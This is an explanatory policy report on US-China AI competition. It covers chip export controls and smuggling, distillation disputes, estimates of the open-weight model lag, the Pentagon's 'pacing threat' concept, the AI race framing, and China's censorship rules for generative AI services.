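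Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure similar to the arithmetic test of 2022. About 760 H200s would reach that threshold, and they would need between five and ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale at which several laws start to treat a model as frontier. The limit therefore rules out serious training in any one data centre, or in several that share their work. But a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts in many separate places, which is enough to answer customers' questions. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm has also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out.

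Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so details may change. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to publish. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was "unprecedented" and a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. It is also slightly odd that Washington has tightened the rules for H200s in Singapore when it has been willing since January to license the same chips for sale inside China, where it has little hope of seeing how anyone uses them.

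### Smuggling

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling does happen and that the supply chain has "sources of leakages". ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

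SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip uses one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server, that is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The two figures cover different periods, and nobody can count smuggled goods exactly, but a large part of China's best computing power may have come from Nvidia chips that the controls were supposed to keep out.

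Nvidia had a strong commercial incentive not to look closely at who was using its chips, but it has come under pressure to do more. Huang resigned in November 2026 after revelations of affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the company then promised to make smaller cloud providers verify who is using its advanced chips and where. Such checks can catch customers who rent chips under a false name, but they are less effective against servers that have already been shipped through several countries and installed in a private data centre.

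### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also use American models to improve their own, even without American chips. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

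Chhabra accuses Chinese laboratories of using the method to "freeload" on American investment and make up for their shortage of chips. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training its reasoning model, R1, on OpenAI's answers. It said the web pages it used for pre-training contained text from other companies' models, which is true of nearly any recent collection of web pages. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers is better than outsiders' evidence about how those answers affected the finished models.

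*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and espionage. The paper gives particular attention to distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could act against it, for example by checking their customers more carefully. But a developer that relied on distillation alone would always need a better model to copy, so it could follow closely but not lead. A developer with good researchers of its own could use the copied answers as a short cut and then go beyond them. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish enough original technical work to belong in the second group.

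### Building faster at home

The Trump administration set out the other half of its policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan listed more than 90 federal actions, many of them intended to remove obstacles or make agencies move faster. It called for quicker environmental reviews of data centres and chip factories, the use of federal land for both, a stronger electricity grid, and support for American open-weight models. It also directed officials to promote exports of American AI and explore ways of checking where advanced chips are located. Like China's AI Plus plan, it had no budget of its own.

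Most federal money for chips comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives over several years and a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. In August 2025 the government converted unpaid grants and other funds for Intel, a struggling chipmaker, into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company, worth $8.9 billion. The Chinese state has likewise held shares in its national chipmakers for a decade, through its Big Fund.

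Electricity may be a harder problem than money. Chhabra reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and keeps far more in reserve. American regional grids typically hold a reserve of about 15 per cent, so a data centre that needs as much power as a city can wait years for a connection. The US government has offered sites owned by the Energy Department and lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. These measures help individual projects but are small compared with the gap in new generating capacity.

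Private companies pay for nearly everything else. The CHIPS Act's manufacturing incentives, spread over several years, total less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The companies were already spending heavily before the Action Plan because they expected customers to pay for the results, so the plan deserves little credit for the amount, though faster permits may have affected where and how soon they could build.

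### How large is the lead?

The United States' largest lead is in computing power, which is also the hardest to measure. Epoch AI's survey of large computing clusters in May 2025 put about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's chips, and it classified machines by location, so a Malaysian data centre rented to a Chinese company did not count as Chinese. American companies have since continued to outspend Chinese ones several times over, and the ratio has probably not narrowed much, though such a survey would miss smuggled chips.

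Estimates of the American lead in chip production vary widely. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies "likely" produced a hundred times as many. The second figure looks too high for a simple count. Nvidia said that it had shipped six million Blackwell processors in about a year. Each package contains two processors, so Nvidia shipped about 15 packages for each of the 200,000 chips that Huawei could make. A ratio of 100 to one is plausible only after adding Google's and Amazon's chips and allowing for quality. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made more generous assumptions about Huawei and still estimated that it would produce 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. By either estimate Huawei was far behind, and McGuire expected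 it to fall further behind as Nvidia's chips improved.

However, national totals of computing power overstate American frontier laboratories' advantage. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. Much of it runs advertising systems, smaller models and other companies' products. A Chinese developer that gets a large share of its country's chips could be closer to its American competitors than the ratio between the countries suggests.

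The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models and Americans the best closed ones, so this is a fairly good measure of the gap between the two countries. Raschka measured a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, but the lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag runs from the day a closed model first reached the same score, so it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and its length can depend as much on the date of measurement as on the model.

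The choice of test matters even more. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a wider gap in hacking and defence skills, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, finds a bigger lag on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the lag on private tests is probably closer to what a customer would notice on an unfamiliar task.

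| What the comparison covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, on average (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber skills (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

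CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar weakness when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks. The US government has an interest in this finding, but Barry's later results also support it.

It is unclear whether the lead has shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at almost ten months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and at 3.4 months for the best open model in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The two use different tests, and R1 was a sudden improvement over V3. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. American companies hold back strong models, so the real lead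 could be longer than any public index shows.

A lead of three to nine months is real but short. It would matter a great deal if it allowed one side to do something the other could never match, but much less to a company choosing software that it will replace next year. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. If so, the United States could keep its lead and still lose customers.

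### Have the controls worked?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just shown that it could train a strong model cheaply, and many people concluded that chips no longer mattered. Amodei argued that training had been getting cheaper every year and that companies spent the savings on more capable models, so a company with few chips would only catch up with the previous year's models. He expected AI that surpassed nearly all people at nearly everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Well-enforced controls would therefore, he argued, determine whether China could build it at about the same time as the United States.

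Chhabra repeated the core of this to the Senate, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra also asked where the competition would stand without the controls. Nobody can know for certain, but the behaviour of Chinese companies offers some evidence. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia and bought smuggled ones, which they probably would not have done if Huawei's chips had been good enough and plentiful.

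Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive in China, argued the other side that same month in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. They said the controls had failed to stop China's progress and had pushed its companies to build their own supply chain and get more from the chips they had. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, makes a commercial version of this argument for investors, saying the controls may be bringing Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, customers that subsidies never could. Before the controls, a Chinese cloud company had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software when Nvidia's worked better. Now it may have no choice, and each customer that switches helps Huawei improve.

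Triolo and Graylin are right that the controls created demand for Chinese chips, but China wanted self-reliance long before. It set up its Big Fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, so lifting the controls would not necessarily give Nvidia the market back. The controls have hurt American companies, but that doesn't show that China would otherwise have given up on making its own chips.

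Their point about efficiency has become stronger. Anthropic's chief science officer reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases it used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that, because the passage says "most", the very largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

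A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 H200s for 100 days. That many chips is a small share of what SemiAnalysis thinks has already reached China, and far fewer than the millions in Amodei's essay. Chip controls cannot reliably stop a large Chinese company from doing one run of this size. The company may not know how to use the chips as well as Anthropic does, but export controls on hardware do not protect that knowledge. Kaplan's disclosure is more believable because it is inconvenient for Anthropic, which has lobbied for the controls for years.

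Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and there are good reasons to agree. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, most of which fail and all of which need chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build this into a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. They use it to forecast the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system can complete. In their model the horizon's growth depends on the growth of compute, so a country whose supply of chips slows down should also find better algorithms more slowly. Because they assume this link, the result supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

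Many improvements also work better at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient might make one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company with few chips could learn of the same technique and still gain much less from it. And every developer needs chips to serve customers after training, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.

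On balance, Kaplan's figures support the critics more than Anthropic. They undermine the most ambitious argument for chip controls, that the controls alone can keep China from training frontier models. One can still argue more modestly that the controls limit how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve. If that is the aim, control over chipmaking tools, enforcement against smuggling and better protection of research secrets matter more than whether a particular Nvidia chip is restricted this year.

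### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. That is almost the reverse of Washington's November rule, which focuses on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse.

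The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so a foreign ministry running a downloaded copy of Kimi could keep using it. New open-source exports would still need a license, though the process would be simplified. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft would give Beijing a legal means of delaying or withholding the next open-weight release, including from countries that had chosen Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington. A month after the proposal, BIS deleted the American export category for model weights along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

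## What does it mean to call China a pacing threat, and does the idea fit AI?

A pacing threat is the rival whose projected abilities a defence ministry measures its own plans against. The Pentagon has treated China as its pacing threat since about 2020. The idea comes from planning for ships, aircraft and missiles, which a ministry can count in a rival's forces and order for itself years ahead. It fits drones and other AI-enabled weapons fairly well, but it fits frontier models badly because nobody can project their abilities in the same way and private companies decide when to build them. Recent calls to "pace" AI development use the word in an unrelated sense, to mean slowing it down.

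### How planners use a pacing threat

Defense planners first pick the rival that would be hardest to beat and a war they might have to fight against it. They estimate what forces the rival could bring to that war in, say, 2035, based on what it has now and how fast it is building. If it has 60 submarines and launches three a year, for example, it will have about 90 in ten years, minus any it retires. The planners then work out what their own side would need to win, compare that with what it is due to have, and ask for money to cover the difference. They assume that a force able to beat the strongest rival can also cope with weaker ones.

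Choosing which war to prepare for matters as much as choosing which rival. Colby (2020), in *Why The Pentagon Should Focus On Taiwan*, warned that competition with China could take many forms and that the Pentagon could not afford to prepare for all of them. "Scenarios lie at the core of military force planning," wrote Colby, who is now the Pentagon's policy chief. Planners also have to choose which years to prepare for. RealClearWorld's *War by Timeframe* (2021) argues that no country with a limited budget can have its strongest possible forces in every period at once. For example, money spent on missiles for a war in 2027 can't be spent on bombers for 2040.

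Keeping pace with a rival is easiest when planners can count its weapons. In *China*, a threat assessment for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Kakutani and Zhang (2026) cite Pentagon figures that China had nuclear warheads in the low 600s through 2024 and probably more than 100 loaded missile silos. China's third aircraft carrier began sea trials that year. Satellites can photograph a silo field or a carrier, and a carrier takes years to build, so a rival has time to respond.

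The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022) concedes that its threat assessments might prove "either over- or underestimated" and that a competitor might modernise its forces at a different rate than the department expected.

### The label from 2018 to 2026

The first Trump administration shifted the Pentagon's attention from terrorists to rival states. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) said that "long-term strategic competitions with China and Russia" were "the principal priorities for the Department", but it did not name either country as the standard for measuring American forces.

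Defense Secretary Mark Esper called China the "pacing threat" in a speech in July 2020. In *Defining Pacing Threats and Challenges to Homeland Defense and Security*, Carlson, Bouffard and Burke say they believe this was the first public use of the term, although they also cite a defence law for 2019 that required the armed services to report on their pacing threats. They found no official definition, and propose that "pacing challenge" mean a long-term risk to American power and "pacing threat" a more immediate and usually military danger.

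The Biden administration preferred the milder word "challenge". *China Remains 'Pacing Challenge' for U.S., Pentagon Press Secretary Says* (Vergun, 2021) reports that the Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, insisted in November 2021 that China was a pacing challenge, "not a pacing threat". The 2022 strategy explained the label by saying that China had modernised nearly every part of its military, with a focus on offsetting American advantages, and that "the PRC is therefore the pacing challenge for the Department". Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, was an "acute threat", which meant it was more urgent but was not the standard for the size and design of American forces.

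Few people kept to the distinction. According to the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, senior Pentagon official Ely Ratner called China the pacing threat shortly before the 2022 strategy came out, and said the coming budget would prioritize weapons "relevant to the China challenge". *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, misquotes the 2022 label as "pacing threat".

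Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, used the strongest version of the phrase in a secret nine-page memo, described in a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes (2025) carried in March 2025. In the memo, which he signed, Hegseth called China "the Department's sole pacing threat" and stopping a sudden Chinese seizure of Taiwan, while defending the American homeland, the "sole pacing scenario". "Sole" meant that planners were to consider a major war only against China, leave Russia largely to European allies, and "assume risk" elsewhere. The Pentagon has since released the Department of Defense's *2025 Interim National Defense Strategic Guidance* (2025) with most of its text blacked out, including any passage that contains the phrase, so the wording rests on the Post's report.

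The *2026 National Defense Strategy*, which the renamed Department of War published in January 2026, was much gentler. It made China the second priority, after defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere. The stated goal was "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them", and the department hoped for "a decent peace". CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that the public text no longer calls China a strategic competitor and does not mention Taiwan directly. President Trump was due to visit Beijing a few months later, which probably explains some of the milder tone.

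Experts disagree about how much the new defense strategy changed. A former Air Force official said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?* that dropping the "pacing challenge" language would make the United States look less resolute. Elaine McCusker, who ran the Pentagon's accounts in Trump's first term, pointed to the weapons it was still buying, such as the F-47 fighter and the B-21 bomber, which are meant for an opponent like China. The strategy also promises a "strong denial defense" along the island chain that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The purchases are better evidence than the strategy's wording, and they show that the Pentagon still measures its forces against China.

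### The missile gap

The best-known case of planning against an exaggerated rival began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs it would soon have, with very little evidence. In August 1958 they judged that Soviet industry could field 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. A later estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the number on launchers by mid-1961 at 140 to 200. The Air Force's intelligence chief leaned towards the top of that range.

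Politicians and newspapers called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it. By September 1961 the agencies had identified Soviet missile sites with certainty for the first time, and they wrote in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961) that this put them on "firmer ground". They cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, according to Weapons and Warfare, but Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four. Day also rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he became president.

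An essay from the CIA (1975) attributes the overestimate of Soviet missiles to "an information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed only in late 1961. But ignorance alone would have produced errors in both directions. The 1958 estimate measured what Soviet factories could build, and the Soviet leadership chose to build far less. The Air Force, whose missile budget depended on the answer, gave some of the highest numbers. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) recounts that the public also compared estimates of future Soviet forces with American budget plans. It says the official estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. The CIA has an obvious interest in this view, though the satellite launch would surely have frightened people anyway.

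Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before most American analysts expected it, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised much of Washington in January 2025. The missile gap is more useful as a guide to checking estimates than as evidence that governments always overestimate. It suggests asking whether anyone has seen the weapons or only calculated that the rival could make them, and who supplied the number and what they hoped to gain.

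### What carries over to AI

Chips and data centres are the part of AI most like a missile force. They are physical, expensive and slow to build, and large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Even so, the number of smuggled Nvidia chips in China is uncertain by a factor of two, and analysts will find software even harder to assess.

A model's measured ability depends on the test, as the differing figures for China's lag show, and companies in both countries may have stronger private models. Carlos Perez, of the American security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, that the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". But American analysts can download China's best open-weight models and test them for weeks, whereas in 1960 they could not get a Soviet missile to test.

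A rival's AI capability is harder to forecast than to measure. A shipyard's output over the past five years is a fair guide to the next five, but a laboratory can find a better training method in an afternoon and have a stronger model a few months later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. If he is right, counting a rival's chips cannot reliably predict what its models will be able to do in ten years. A ministry that planned for the AI of 2036 the way it plans for submarines would have to guess at the numbers.

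The Pentagon can respond to a pacing threat by ordering more submarines, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide when to train a new AI model, and they do so mainly for other customers. The 2022 National Defense Strategy accepted this by making the Pentagon a "fast-follower" in AI, meaning it adopts what companies have already developed. But the Pentagon cannot always get that technology on its own terms. Its talks with Anthropic broke down when the company refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

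Advances in AI also spread to rivals. The 2018 National Defense Strategy summary predicted that technology from the commercial sector would also reach "state competitors and non-state actors." A developer can lose much of its advantage once others study its published work or copy its model's answers, whereas a navy does not lose its advantage when a rival sees its ships.

Matching a rival's AI models does not counter them as directly as matching its submarines does, because submarines can hunt other submarines. A better American model does not by itself stop a Chinese one from finding a flaw in a hospital's software. Finding the flaw first may be only part of the solution, because somebody also has to fix it.

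The idea of a pacing threat works better for AI in weapons. China is deploying autonomous drones quickly and adding drone swarms to its military doctrine, according to The Cipher Brief's account of American intelligence findings. Planners can estimate how many drones China's factories make, consider how China would use them in a war over Taiwan, and buy jammers, interceptors and drones in response. Armies usually take years to absorb new software, so a three-month lead between laboratories is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", according to The Cipher Brief. Aaron Estes, a former defence official who now works for a security company, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever connects them to command systems and real operational data. If he is right, the Pentagon should track how Chinese units use AI more closely than how Chinese models score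 on benchmarks.

It should also look at its own units. Most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut, and the Army did not announce a project to build systems that work without one until March 2026. In January 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy for faster military adoption, arguing that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. He was right to address slow adoption, which is a real weakness. But no public measure shows how quickly the Chinese military is adopting AI, so the public can't judge whether the US is moving too slowly by comparison.

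### From yardstick to race

A defense ministry keeps measuring itself against a pacing threat for as long as that rival remains the strongest. In the race framing, by contrast, one country reaches a finish line first and the other loses, perhaps for good. The finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else.

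Fear of losing to China spread in Washington after Beijing published its national AI plan in 2017. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on chipmaking tools. These proposals fit a long competition. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a comparison with a project that had a clear endpoint, building the first atomic bomb.

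A study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim traces how companies helped to spread the idea. One of the four presents much of the study's argument in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article follows public statements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns, government contracts and the careers of officials from 2017 onwards, and argues that technology companies used the race with China to win contracts, looser regulation and, in some cases, export controls.

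In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money to help the company keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Figures for 2025 clearly show the United States spending more than China.

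The lobbying grew with the industry. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz financed the site. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and ties it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China to AGI. He then launched a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

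This kind of evidence shows who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but not how much the argument changed policy, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China. A financial interest, such as shares in a chipmaker, also doesn't make someone's argument wrong. Transformer has interests too, as the article discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for some of the think-tank work that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

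A bigger problem for the race argument is that people use it to justify opposing policies. Anthropic invokes China to support chip controls, while Nvidia invokes it to oppose them. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Since the same premise is used to support both positions, the choice between them must depend on something else, such as how soon AGI will arrive or who will buy the chips.

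The Trump administration has since changed what it means to win the AI race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, as the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Under that definition, the two countries are competing for market share, which nobody wins permanently. The goal is also fairly close to what Beijing says it wants from AI.

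### What is China aiming at?

China's official plans give little support to the claim that its government is racing to AGI. The AI Plus plan of 2025 sets targets for wide use of AI and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term that Americans translate as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which benefit a country through wide use.

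Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made a similar case in The Wire China in 2025, arguing that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close, that Beijing has not made it a national target, and that there were no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the study of company lobbying, so the two sources are not independent. But Kyle Chan reached a compatible conclusion in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines.

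The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, though they have had far less money than their American competitors. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models are the way to get there. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, believe a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world. If Beijing listens to them, its spending on humanoid robots could be a way of pursuing AGI, and Americans looking only for giant language models would miss it.

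American intelligence agencies take a harder view of China's ambitions. In their March 2026 annual threat assessment, they called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. They also described a national effort in which civilian companies serve the military. The Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in February, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, has found DeepSeek's technology in the Chinese military's hospital system. Hospital use is very different from missile targeting, but it shows that the military can draw on a private developer's work.

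None of this contradicts the evidence from the plans. A government can want to lead the world in AI, and use it for war, without believing that one laboratory will soon build a machine that decides the competition. Beijing seems to want AI throughout its economy and armed forces while keeping its options open on AGI. Wide use could be a strategic advantage. The United States ranks only 24th in the world for AI adoption in this year's AI Index from Stanford University, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Singapore.

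Official plans are weak evidence for this reading because they can leave out secret programmes, as published American plans left out the original Manhattan Project. The better evidence has been that Beijing had made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, which Transformer treats as necessary for a serious state push towards AGI. Two later developments make that less reassuring. In June, Bloomberg reported on a national data-centre network, mostly under state companies, which suggests that Beijing may soon control much more computing power, even if it intends most of it for ordinary users. And a frontier training run may now need only a small share of the chips already in China, so outsiders could easily miss one.

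Evidence of a race would include Beijing reserving a large share of the new network for one laboratory, setting a date and a budget for AGI, or ordering the leading companies to pool their researchers or stop publishing their best models. China's proposed export controls would make it easier to hold models back, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, less than three weeks after the proposal. If the best Chinese laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, American analysts would have good reason to change their minds.

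### Planning for what a rival could do

A defence planner might reply that China's present intentions hardly matter, because leaders can change their minds in a week, while a country that has neglected its defences may need ten years to rebuild them. Chinese companies already train models only months behind the American ones. If Beijing decided next spring that AGI was within reach, it would have the researchers, the factories and at least some of the chips to try to build it, so the United States should prepare now.

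The reply is sound but incomplete, because no defence ministry plans by ability alone. Britain and France could destroy American cities with nuclear missiles, but the Pentagon doesn't size its forces against them. In 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, justified the focus on China partly by its "clearly stated intentions" and its coercion of its neighbours. Judging by ability alone also helped produce the estimate of 500 Soviet missiles, since Soviet factories may well have been able to make that many.

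Whether China's abilities can justify a US policy depends on the consequences of being wrong about the threat. If China never tries for AGI, the United States will still benefit from having fixed the software in its power stations, tested Chinese models and learned to shoot down swarms of drones. A crash programme to reach AGI first is worthwhile only if AGI is close, if arriving first brings a lasting advantage, and if China would otherwise get there. Its supporters have to argue for each of those conditions, and pointing to China's abilities helps mainly with the last. The programme could also provoke the race it was meant to win, and it would create safety risks.

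A Chinese planner who used the same method, looking only at abilities, would conclude that China needed to hurry. American companies spend several times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese ones, hold most of the world's best chips and sell their models to the Pentagon. The planner would have to ignore the US government's statement in January that it had no wish to strangle or humiliate China.

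## Do AI models carry the values of the country that built them?

Chinese models reflect some of their government's politics. They refuse or slant answers on subjects that the government censors, and much of this persists when users download a model and run it themselves. On moral questions such as divorce or corporal punishment, though, their answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. American models also have political leanings. They describe the Chinese government more favorably when asked in Chinese, probably because their training data includes Chinese state media.

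### China's rules and the test

China's rules for chatbots extend its older system of internet censorship, in which companies remove forbidden content themselves and the government punishes those that remove too little. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values". These are officially twelve ideals, including prosperity, democracy and patriotism, and it would be hard to test whether a service upholds them. But the article also lists what a service must not produce, such as content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity. A company whose service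 could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The CAC counted 238 such filings in 2024.

A technical standard gives companies a way to measure this. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial website, describes it as recommended rather than mandatory, but a company that ignored it would probably struggle to pass the CAC's assessment.

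The company starts by checking its training data. An early draft of the rules, described in Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, required companies to blacklist any source with more than 5 per cent illegal or inappropriate content. The company then compiles at least 10,000 keywords for its filters and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement.

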